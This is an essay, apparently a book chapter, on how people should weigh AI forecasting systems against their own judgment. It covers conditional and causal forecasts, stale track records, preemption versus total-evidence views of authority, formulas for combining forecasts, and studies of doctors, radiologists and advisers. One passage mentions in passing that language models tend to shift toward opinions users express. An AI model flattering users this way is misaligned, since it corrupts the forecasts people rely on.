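
### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. About a year before Alexander's November article, the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

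Records on conditional questions are also slow to build, because nobody can score a forecast whose condition never occurs. If each condition has a 10% chance, 3,300 questions will yield about 330 scores. Checking whether the forecasts are consistent with each other requires no outcomes. Suppose a system gives the opposition a 50% chance of winning, and gives a recession a 30% chance if the opposition wins and a 10% chance if it loses. It must then give a recession a 20% chance overall; otherwise, at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

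People who ask a conditional question often want the answer to a causal one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy will be weak on election day. The opposition would win 70% of the time in a weak economy and 40% in a strong one. The chance of a recession the next year is 50% after a weak economy and 10% after a strong one, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 32% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the chance of recession. A voter who used such forecasts to choose a party would be misled about the effect of the election, even if the forecaster had a perfect record on conditional questions.

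The remedy is to make separate forecasts for weak and strong economies, and then for every other factor that could influence both the election and the recession. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system could forecast them all at a higher cost. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Good results there would show that a system can interpret the task correctly, but researchers would still need evidence that its performance in games carries over to elections.

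There is hardly any record for long-range questions. Alexander knows of only one useful study, which followed forecasts for 25 years, and all the forecasters were human. Extrapolating from short-range results is risky, because in the hurricane table, forecasting four days further ahead reversed the ranking in the Atlantic.

### When a record goes stale

A forecasting formula can also lose accuracy on the kind of question it was built for when the population changes. In Burgess's parole table, 28.5% of the men broke parole. Suppose this rises to 40% in a later decade, while each fact in a man's record is as strong a sign of violation or compliance as before. Every man's odds of violation are then about 1.67 times what the table implies. The risk rises from 34% to 46% for men with ten points, and from 23% to 33% for men with eleven. The table still ranks the men correctly, but a board that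 uses it to release anyone with a risk below 25% would wrongly release the men with eleven points.

A change in the overall rate is easy to correct for, since the parole board only needs to find the new rate and adjust the odds. A change in how well a fact about a man predicts his behavior on parole is harder to correct for. By the time Illinois adopted such tables, during the Depression, many reliable workers had lost their jobs. Unemployment may then have been a weaker predictor than it was when Burgess collected his data, and measuring the difference would have required new cases.

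The National Hurricane Center updates the size of its forecast cone every year to keep the figures current. The cone is the widening shape on the map that shows where a storm's center will probably go. The agency sizes it so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside, with separate figures for each ocean and lead time. At five days, the 2026 radius is 200 nautical miles in the Atlantic and 138 in the eastern Pacific. A shorter window would better reflect recent improvements, but it would include fewer storms.

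Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has argued that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition." The 2026 hurricane season was a useful test of this. A very strong El Niño brought record wind shear to parts of the Atlantic and a record number of hurricanes to the Pacific, which made the forecasts of how many storms would form badly wrong. Yet Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model, which had learned from past storms, was still beating the official path forecasts in October. So a record is still useful in new conditions unless they change something the forecast depends on. People also learn from the past, and human forecasters gave the Millennium Problem the same 5% as the machines did.

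### An objection that is always available

Every question differs in some way from all earlier ones, so anyone who dislikes a forecast can claim that the question is outside the machine's record. Suppose a user asks a machine 100 questions, already agrees with its answers to 80, and dismisses the other 20 as outside its record. The user has not changed their mind on any of the questions, though they may feel that they defer to the machine 80% of the time.

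Alexander called the treaty question outside the AI systems' range, but he didn't raise that objection to their forecasts about respiratory infections in 2040, even though no AI system has a record on 14-year questions either. He had a human forecast that agreed with the AI systems on infections, which is some reason to treat the two questions differently, but that agreement doesn't change what the systems' record covers.

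Institutions can choose convenient reference classes too. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official hurricane forecast is more skillful than any individual model. His claim roughly fits the National Hurricane Center's averages for 2023 to 2025, which leave out DeepMind's model. It doesn't fit the path forecasts for 2025, the only one of those years in which the center used that model.

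The objection is a good one when the user can name the difference and show that it has mattered before. "This is about a storm's strength, and the model's record is better on paths" passes that test. "This situation is unprecedented" usually doesn't. Users can make the objection more credible by doing some of the work before they look at the forecast:

1. Write down whether the question is ordinary, conditional or causal, and how far ahead it looks. Then count the machine's scored forecasts of that kind.
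2. Split the record by subject and by lead time, and see whether the ranking changes.
3. Find out what data the system learned from and whether they cover the new subject.
4. Ask the system some related questions that will have answers within weeks, and score them.
5. Decide how much weight the forecast will get, whatever it turns out to be.

The hurricane center tested AI models before using them for operational decisions, and by the time Isaias formed, its forecasters had more than a year of experience with DeepMind's model. So they already had a reason to follow it when its forecast differed from those of the traditional models.

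### Whether the person's record is any closer

A question outside the machine's record may also be outside the person's. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI includes 60 superforecasters who had proved their accuracy in geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their record is also on a subject other than AI. Replacing an AI system with a superforecaster would not have helped anyone predict the Riemann proof.

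Specialists sometimes have a record on questions closer to the one being asked. Alexander says AI experts, including many safety advocates, have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. This is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do next year, but a weaker reason to trust them about a treaty, which depends on what two governments will agree to.

Good Judgment argues that people have the advantage on geopolitical questions with little data. The claim is plausible, but the benchmarks contain too few such questions to show whether people or machines forecast them better. Robert de Neufville puts less weight on human judgment than he used to. In Telling the Future, he argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do, while an AI system can look up a base rate for almost every part of a forecast. Preseen's system, for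 example, read election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia. Such thorough research should help most where the past is a good guide but hard to search, and will help least on subjects like AI progress, where the obvious base rates have been misleading.

Most people who consider overriding a machine are neither superforecasters nor specialists. Suppose the machine's overall lead over such a person is 0.05 in Brier score, and that lead varies by 0.03 from one kind of question to another. The machine would have about a 95% chance of being the better forecaster on a kind of question that neither has forecast before.

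## What to believe when you and the machine disagree

You can know that a machine forecasts better than you on average and still not know what to believe about a particular question. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Suppose you had already thought about it and estimated 30%. You could adopt the 7%, keep your 30%, or choose a number in between.

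Philosophers have debated how to treat a superior source's judgment, mainly with human experts in mind. On the *preemption* view, that judgment should replace your own reasons, while on the *total evidence* view, you should weigh it as one strong reason alongside your own.

### The track-record argument

Under preemption, once you recognize a source as an authority on some question, its answer replaces your own reasons. You still have those reasons, but you shouldn't use them to adjust the answer. The idea began as part of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Zagzebski allows an authority to be a person, an object or even a strategy, so a forecasting system could qualify.

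The main argument for preemption is that if the machine has the better track record, overriding it will lower your accuracy unless you can tell which disagreements you have right. Suppose the machine gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, you get 65 right, and your mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. You will then disagree on about 41 questions, and the machine will be right on 28 of them. If you always side with the machine, you get 80 right. If you back yourself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you get 72 or 73.

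Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, suggests avoiding this by deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. This improves your record only if your certainty reliably picks out the authority's mistakes. Defenders of deference reply that if you can do that, you are the better source on those questions, so the authority was never your superior there. They are right, but in practice you still have to find out whether your certainty is reliable.

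Arnon Keren accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski gives the wrong justification for it. He points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that you can make fewer mistakes than the expert by suspending judgment in some of the cases where you disagree. In the example, you would answer only the 59 questions on which you and the machine agree, and get seven wrong. Your error rate would be 12%, compared with the machine's 20%, but you would leave the other 41 questions unanswered.

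You can do better than either forecast alone by giving the machine's answer a higher probability when you agree with it than when you disagree. The machine is right 52 times out of 59 (88%) when you agree and 68% of the time when you disagree. Using those percentages as your probabilities gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.150, compared with 0.160 if you give the machine's answer 80% every time. If you keep 88% when you agree but give 50% when you disagree, the score is 0.164.

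Your opinion can improve the forecast even if you never reverse the machine's verdict. The track-record argument shows that you shouldn't reverse it without a way of spotting the machine's mistakes, but not that your view should get no weight. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that political and epistemic authority are too different for Raz's argument to apply to belief. The difference that matters for forecasting is that people either obey an order or don't, but they can settle on a probability between their own and the machine's.

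### Implausible answers

Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend versions of the total evidence view. Its defenders often use the case of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's judgment replaces the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing.

Defenders of preemption reply that the patient can still use their own beliefs about safe doses to reconsider whether the doctor is an authority. Since the patient is surer that 4,000 pills would be harmful than that the doctor is reliable, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority.

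The same reasoning applies to a forecasting system. Suppose it misreads one question in 100, and a fifth of its answers to misread questions look absurd to you, compared with one in 1,000 of its other answers. An absurd answer then raises the odds of a misreading from 1:99 to about 2:1, so it's worth checking how the system understood the question. A forecast of 7% when you expected 30% is much weaker evidence of a misreading. If a fifth of the answers to misread questions and a tenth of the others surprise you that much, the odds rise only to about 1:50.

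This reply lets preemption handle the pills case but makes the view less distinctive, because you now use everything you know, including how plausible the particular answer seems, to decide whether to defer. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version on which you may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. That version is close to a total evidence view that gives the authority a lot of weight.

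Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises a different objection. We want to understand things and not only be right about them, and someone whose only reason for believing 7% is that the system produced that number understands very little about infections. They also can't tell which news should change the number. This is a real drawback, but you can avoid it by adopting the machine's number and then studying the reasons for it.

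The total evidence view also has a weakness, because it doesn't specify how much weight to give the machine. Someone who moves from 30% to 29% after seeing the machine's 7% forecast could say they had weighed it.

### The best weight for your own view

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone (*The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted in a 2010 collection).

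Suppose that you and the machine are both unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too high or too low. Let m be the typical size (standard deviation) of the machine's errors and h the typical size of yours. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if your errors are unrelated to the machine's and close to 1 if you nearly always err together. If your forecast gets a weight of w and the machine's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined forecast's error is

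w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (m² − rhm) / (m² + h² − 2rhm).

If your errors are one and a half times as large as the machine's and the correlation is 0.3, then m is 1, h is 1.5, and w is 0.55/2.35, or about 23%. Adding your less accurate forecast at that weight reduces the error variance by about 13%, from 1 to about 0.87.

The result depends heavily on the correlation:

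| Correlation of errors | Best weight for you | Reduction in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0% | none |
| 0.8 | −24% | 5% |

Your weight reaches zero when r equals m/h, which is 0.67 here. Preemption gives exactly the right advice at that point, and the total evidence view does when r is lower. So in forecasting, which view of authority is right depends on how much worse you are than the machine and how often you make the same mistakes, both of which we can measure.

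When the correlation between your errors and the machine's is above 0.67, the best weight on your forecast is negative. Your errors are then largely exaggerated versions of the machine's, so if your forecast is higher than the machine's, the truth is probably lower than both. In the infection example, your forecast of 30% would be a reason to go below the machine's 7%. Hardly anyone knows the correlation well enough to try this. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that keeping the weights between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but makes the combined forecast much less erratic.

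*Combining Forecasts* (2020) notes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. You and an AI system probably read much of the same news, and the system reads more of it. If your errors are twice as large as the machine's, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to reduce the weight on your forecast to zero.

A person who is as accurate as the machine should get half the weight, however correlated their errors are, as long as the correlation is below 1. At a correlation of 0.8, splitting the weight evenly reduces the error variance by 10%. In the recent contests, the best human forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best AI systems, so they, unlike most people, have good reason to average their forecasts with the machine's.

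### When you have to guess the weight

The formula assumes that you know m, h and r, but in practice you have to estimate them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show what this costs. If you estimate the weight from separate data, the error variance of the combined forecast increases by

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the gap between the two forecasts).

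In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the second term is 2.35, so the benefit of combining is 0.234² × 2.35, or about 0.13. Comparing the two expressions shows that the benefit disappears once the standard error of your weight is as large as the weight.

For yes-or-no events, you need a long record to get the standard error that low, because the outcomes are noisy. Suppose the Brier score is around 0.16 and your forecasts typically differ from the machine's by 10 percentage points. After n questions, the squared standard error of your weight is roughly 0.16/(n × 0.1²). You would need about 290 scored questions to bring the standard error down to 23%, and you would then do only as well as someone who copied the machine.

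Claeskens and colleagues were trying to explain why a simple average of forecasts often does better than one with estimated weights. But a simple average is a poor choice when one forecaster is much worse than the other. In the example, equal weights give an error variance of 1.04, so you would have done better to ignore your own view.

Another shortcut is to weight each forecaster by past accuracy and ignore the correlation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, reports that this has worked better than trying to estimate correlations. Here, your forecast would get a weight of 31%. Compared with using the machine's forecast alone, that weighting lowers the error variance by 12% if the true correlation is 0.3, but raises it by 12% if the correlation is 0.67.

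A small fixed weight on your own forecast is safer. A 10% weight reduces the error variance by about 9% if the correlation between your errors and the machine's is 0.3. It increases the variance by about 1% if the correlation is 0.67, and by only about 5% if it is 0.8. If you have never scored your forecasts, you can't justify a weight much larger than 10%.

### From 30% to 10%

Suppose you do have a good record and decide your view deserves a quarter of the weight. One way to combine the two probabilities is to use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds or subtracts a fixed amount on this scale, and the difference between 1% and 10% is large, as it should be.

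The machine's 7% is odds of 7 to 93, which gives log-odds of −2.59. Your 30% gives −0.85. The weighted average is

¾ × (−2.59) + ¼ × (−0.85) = −2.15

which converts back to a probability of about 10%. You had thought the event more than four times as likely as the machine did, and you end up only three percentage points above it.

A weighted average of the percentages themselves would give about 13%. This is the right method if one of the two forecasts is correct and you don't know which. It is also the basis of a model by the philosopher Bokros, which Lange cites in support of the total evidence view:

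new probability = c × (machine's forecast) + (1 − c) × (your forecast)

Here c is the probability that the machine is the better source on this question. If you are certain that it is, c is 1 and you copy its forecast, as preemption requires. If you are 90% sure, you move your forecast to 9.3%. Bokros judges such rules by the expected accuracy of the beliefs they produce. Since we are almost never certain that someone else is the better source, Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly every case, although your own view should barely matter when the other source is a real expert.

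The model is easy to use, but c is not quite the right quantity, because you can be sure that the machine is better than you without being sure that you can't improve on its forecast. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, you know that the machine is better, so c is 1 and the model gives your view no weight. The Bates and Granger formula gives it 23%.

Bokros addresses the case where the machine has all your evidence. An expert who hears that a layperson has reached the same conclusion from the same evidence has no reason to become more confident. That holds if the expert never makes mistakes, but Kaufmann and Wittmann's results suggest that human judges apply their own knowledge inconsistently, and AI systems can also give different numbers on different runs. A second reading of the same evidence can cancel out some of this noise, though it needn't be yours. Averaging several runs of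 the machine removes much of the same noise and leaves less for your view to correct.

### Reasons the machine has already used

To combine your forecast with the machine's, you need to know which evidence they share. Suppose you both start from a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each of you then reads a report that triples the odds, which raises both forecasts to 25%. If you read the same report, 25% is correct, but if you read two independent reports, the odds should triple twice, to even, and the correct forecast is 50%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 25% in both cases, which is too low when the reports are independent.

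People who adjust a machine's forecast for their own reasons risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose FutureSearch's system forecasts 7% on infections, and you went as high as 30% because of a promising vaccine trial, which you think triples the odds. If the system missed the trial, you should triple its odds, which raises the 7% to about 18%. But the system cited 212 sources. If the trial was among them, the 7% already includes it, and moving to 18% counts it twice.

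This mistake is easy to make because the reason behind your own estimate still feels relevant after you have seen the forecast. You may think, "The forecast is 7%, but there is also the vaccine trial." Adjusting for the trial is justified only if the machine had no information about it or made a large error in weighing it, and you need some evidence of that besides the forecast being lower than yours.

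The philosopher Adam Elga has proposed that someone with evidence an expert lacks should believe what the expert would believe if the expert had it too. This rule is hard to follow when the expert is a human you can't consult. An amateur detective who finds a new clue may not know whether it helps or hurts the police's case, because that depends on what other evidence the police have.

With an AI system, you can often supply the missing fact and run the forecast again, which Lange recommends as one way to bring in your own reasons. It is best to leave out your own estimate, because language models tend to shift toward opinions that users express. If the forecast rises from 7% to 15%, you have learned roughly how much the fact adds to the rest of the evidence. If it hardly moves, the system either had already included the fact or gave it little weight, and its written reasoning may show which.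 Broken-leg cases, where the fact is rare and decisive, are a separate problem.

### Trusting a forecaster without copying the number

Under preemption, preferring a source's judgment to your own means adopting its number. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. On its account, you defer to a source when you would rather let it make your decisions than make them yourself, as if you were giving it "power of attorney." You can defer in this sense and still think the source's numbers need correcting.

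Take a weather forecaster with this record over 100 days:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 0% | 36 | 0 | 0% |

When this forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain, you should believe 70%. Suppose that each day you can pay $72 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Without the forecasts, you know only that it rains on 28% of days, so you never buy. If you let the forecaster decide, you buy on the 24 days when the forecast is at least 75%. You spend $1,728 and collect $1,800, for a profit of $72, so you do better by letting the forecaster decide than by deciding without the forecasts.

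But if you can see the forecasts, you can do better still by reading 75% as 70%. You would then buy only on the four days when rain was certain, and make $112. You and the forecaster together do better than the forecaster alone, which does better than you alone.

Dorst and colleagues call the condition behind this *Total Trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the source's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

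In the example, it rained on 18 of the 24 days when the forecast was 75% or more, which is exactly 75%. If you trust a source only on certain questions, you also need the corresponding condition for low estimates, which this forecaster meets. The stricter rule that you should believe 75% whenever the source's forecast is 75% is called *Reflection*.

Reflection also fails when a source is uncertain whether it is the best forecaster available. Suppose a system gives itself an 80% chance of being the best. Under Reflection, you must adopt all its opinions on the assumption that it is the best, including that 80%. You would then be only 80% sure of something you had already assumed. Total Trust avoids this contradiction because it requires only that your estimate be at or above a threshold when the source's estimate is.

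Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust a source's estimate of something exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable scoring rule. A better Brier score is therefore not enough for total trust. A machine could be excellent on most questions but give a 1% chance to events that happen 6% of the time. This error raises its Brier score on those events by only 0.0025, but a person who relied on the machine would wrongly refuse, every time, to pay $3 to insure against a $100 loss from such an event. Before letting a machine decide, you should check its calibration near the probability at which your decision would change.

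You need a long record to know how much to correct a source's numbers. In the example, 70% and 75% differ by one rainy day in 20, and it would take about 600 forecasts of 75% to distinguish the two reliably. Someone who trims a machine's forecasts after a few misses is probably responding to chance, and will do worse than someone who uses them unchanged.

### Deferring to AI by default

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know. A system that influences what people read can strengthen its own authority in ways they don't notice. And if the system gives no reasons for its answer, a user who sets aside their own reasons has none to replace them.

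The last objection is weaker against the forecasting services of 2026, which can provide long reports with their sources. A user can search the report for the vaccine trial. But the report may not include everything that influenced the forecast, so finding the trial there doesn't prove that the system gave it the right weight.

Lange's own proposal is to defer to a recognized AI authority by default, and to withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions:

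1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. You have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

According to Lange, this keeps human experts thinking about their cases, so they are less likely to lose their skills. It also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when a condition applies. And it explains why distrust of an AI system can be rational.

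Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but a user who finds that none of the conditions applies defers, which is hard to distinguish from preemption. The Bates and Granger formula suggests that most people lose very little by deferring, because their errors are large and correlated with the machine's. A skilled forecaster who reasons differently from the machine would lose more. With the error sizes used above and a correlation of 0.3, deferring completely gives up a 13% reduction in error variance.

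The conditions also don't determine what you should believe once you stop deferring. Suppose one good system forecasts 7% and another forecasts 20%. The third condition applies, but you should settle between the two forecasts, and their disagreement gives you no reason to return to 30%. In the infections case, the other system and the superforecaster broadly agreed with the 7%, so your estimate should have been close to their range unless you had evidence they had all missed.

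Alexander could appeal to the first condition for the treaty between the United States and China. If the question is unfamiliar, the systems' forecasts are less certain, but that doesn't make Alexander's own judgment more reliable.

Lange expects few current systems to meet the requirements, which include sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to detect problems. These are reasonable requirements for a system that will diagnose patients. But people who reject a machine for not meeting these requirements usually fall back on their own judgment, which hardly ever meets them either and could be far less accurate than a machine that falls well short of them.

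## When an exception to the machine forecast is justified

In Paul Meehl's example of a good exception, as Recht retells it, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going near zero. This holds even for someone who has always predicted Glotz's Fridays less accurately than the table, because noticing a broken leg takes no forecasting skill.

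The broken leg justifies an override partly because it is obvious. Two people who see the cast will agree that the leg is broken, so there is little risk of a false alarm. The table also leaves out broken legs, so adjusting the forecast for one doesn't count it twice. It omits them because they are too rare to provide enough past cases.

Most importantly, the broken leg is strong enough evidence to reverse the forecast. A 90% chance that Glotz goes to the movies is odds of 9 to 1, so a fact makes staying home more likely only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that condition. But suppose a colleague sees that Glotz looks tired, which is twice as common on Fridays when he stays home. That is real evidence, but it only lowers the odds of his going to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance, so the colleague should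 still expect him at the movies.

When someone feels that "this one is different" but names no specific fact, nobody can check whether the difference is real, how much it should change the odds, or whether the forecast already accounts for it. The feeling may still be right, since people sometimes notice things they can't put into words, and Meehl proposed a way to test whether it is.

### Keeping a record of exceptions

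In the last paragraph of his 1954 book, Meehl imagines a clinician who claims that a case is different, or who feels surer than usual. He thought the only rational response was to check how often the clinician is right in such cases. If the actuarial table does better on them, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him."

This test is hard to pass because true exceptions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases are true exceptions, which the machine always gets wrong. The machine is right in 85% of the other 980, or 833 cases. An observant person catches 18 of the 20 exceptions but also overrides the machine in 10% of the ordinary cases.

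Catching the exceptions gains 18 correct forecasts. The 98 false alarms replace about 83 correct forecasts with wrong ones and fix only about 15 errors, a net loss of about 69. The person finishes with about 782 correct forecasts, 51 fewer than the machine alone.

If f is the share of ordinary cases that the person overrides, the net change in correct forecasts is

18 − 980 × f × (0.85 − 0.15) = 18 − 686f

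which is zero when f is about 2.6%.

| Share of ordinary cases overridden | Net change in correct forecasts | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +18 | 100% |
| 1% | +11 | 70% |
| 2.6% | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | −16 | 38% |
| 10% | −51 | 28% |

The last column is easier to measure, because no one has to decide which cases were true exceptions. On a yes-or-no question, an override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

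The person in the example would probably be surprised to fail, because they caught nine out of ten exceptions and will remember those successes. But only 18 of their 116 overrides were true exceptions. Behavioral Scientist calls this habit of finding exceptions where there are none "seeing broken legs everywhere."

If someone's overrides are right only 28% of the time, about 30 of them will usually be enough to show that the true rate is below half. If 45% are right, it takes about 600 to show this reliably. The test can therefore identify careless overriders, but many people will never make enough overrides to learn whether theirs are slightly harmful or slightly helpful.

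The record is more useful if the person writes down the reason for each override before the outcome is known. Suppose that for 20 of the 116 overrides, the person cited a fact the machine lacked, and that these included all 18 true exceptions. Those 20 gained about 17 correct forecasts, while the 96 based on a feeling lost about 67. The person should then override the machine only when they can cite a fact it lacks.

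Meehl's test works only if someone learns what would have happened without the override. When a parole board detains a man whom the formula rated safe, nobody learns whether he would have broken parole. Where the stakes are low enough, an organization can find out what happens without an override by following the machine in a random tenth of the cases where someone claims an exception.

### Does the person know something the machine doesn't?

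People with useful information can still fail Meehl's test, because they may overreact to that information. To find out whether people have information that the machine forecast lacks, researchers need a test that does not depend on whether people or the machine are more accurate overall.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether experts use information missing from an algorithm's inputs, and tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates each patient's risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

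The test compares pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts. No formula that uses only those facts can tell the two patients apart. In some pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the right patient in about half of these pairs.

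Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were of this kind, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The chance of doing that well by tossing a coin is less than 1 in 10 billion. Yet admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right for 66% of all patients, compared with 55% for the doctors.

Patients counted as needing care if they received urgent treatment in the hospital, but being admitted may make such treatment more likely, which would make the doctors look better than they were. This bias is reduced because a different specialist usually decided on treatment, and because patients who were sent home and came back within 30 days also counted as needing care.

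A hospital that knows its doctors have extra information still has to work out which patients they should assess. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found 669 different combinations of the nine facts among 2,893 of the patients, and most combinations were shared by very few patients. So they merged the patients into seven larger groups, within which simple decision trees could not separate high risks from low ones. Within some of these groups, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would need care. But when the researchers used those decisions to adjust the forecasts for 724 other patients, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

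Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the same idea to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally accurate. However, all eight models gave a positive diagnosis for 148 of the patients, so their diagnoses could not separate the sick from the healthy in this group. The radiologists could to some extent. One of them correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients while still identifying 84% of the sick ones.

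The case for overriding the models in that group is weaker than it looks, because replacing their diagnosis with a radiologist's would have gained one correct answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The models were therefore right about 106 patients, and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107.

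The radiologists' opinions are more useful for adjusting the probability. About 72% of the group had the condition, but the figure was 79% among patients whom the first radiologist also called positive and 49% among the others. Using those two percentages in place of 72% improves the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. The radiologist's opinion therefore adds information, but even a clear disagreement with the models lowers the forecast only to about 50%.

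Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove a general version of this result. Let c be the covariance between a person's judgment and the outcome within a group of cases that the models can't tell apart, and let v be the variance of the judgment within that group. The best straight-line adjustment for the judgment reduces the squared error by c²/v. A judgment between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼, so the reduction is at least 4c². For the first radiologist, c is about 0.055, so the reduction must be at least 0.012. The actual reduction was 0.016.

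The X-ray result may make the radiologists look better than they are, because the "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who probably share some of their habits. In a second experiment, the correct answer was more certain. People looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, and a model was right 72.2% of the time. Even so, the people's guesses helped predict success among groups that the model had rated alike. The model had only 33 measurements from each photograph, so a model given the whole photograph might have picked up what the people saw.

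### Advisers and forecasters

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged students at risk. The advisers could choose from 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a student's schedule. Five kinds, which made up 67% of all interventions, predicted students' later grades or enrollment in ways that the students' background data could not explain.

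Schechtman and colleagues stress that this does not prove expertise. Advice can change the outcome it seems to predict, and a student who asks for help with next semester's schedule was probably coming back anyway. The researchers matched students on facts recorded when they first enrolled, so an adviser who reacted to last semester's grades would seem to have special knowledge, although a computer could easily have used those grades.

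The advisers' notes are better evidence that they had information the software lacked. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together. Another had missed an appointment while sorting out a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. The advisers' reasons for acting were so varied that a few more database columns would not have captured them.

People who forecast public events may have much less private information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, on ForecastBench questions. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963, and combining the two sets of forecasts did no better than the recalibrated human forecasts alone.

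That correlation is questionable because the uncorrected human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from forecasting 50% every time. Something unusual in the data may have affected both sets of errors. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216, but combining the forecasts still reduced the error by less than 3%.

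*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI system's value to a person depends on what the system's and the person's information are worth together, not on the system's accuracy alone. It measures that value by how far the information could reduce losses if someone used it perfectly, though people often use it imperfectly. In one experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the machine.

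### Accepting the forecast but acting differently

A person can appear to override a forecast without disagreeing with it. They may accept the machine's probability and still prepare for the less likely outcome because being unprepared for it would do much more harm than preparing needlessly.

The emergency doctors may have done this. They admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it. If sending home a patient who needs care is 19 times as bad as admitting one who doesn't, then, as in the parole example, this ratio sets the threshold, and the doctor should admit anyone with a risk above 5%. Counting an unnecessary admission as 1, the expected harm for a patient with a 10% risk is 1.9 if they are sent home and 0.9 if they are admitted. A doctor who admits this patient on these grounds accepts the machine's forecast that the patient will probably be fine.

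The next table applies these costs to 1,000 patients, using the rounded accuracy figures from the study.

| Who is admitted | Correct decisions | Patients wrongly sent home | Unneeded admissions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 55% | 4 | 441 | 520 |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 8 | 389 | 540 |
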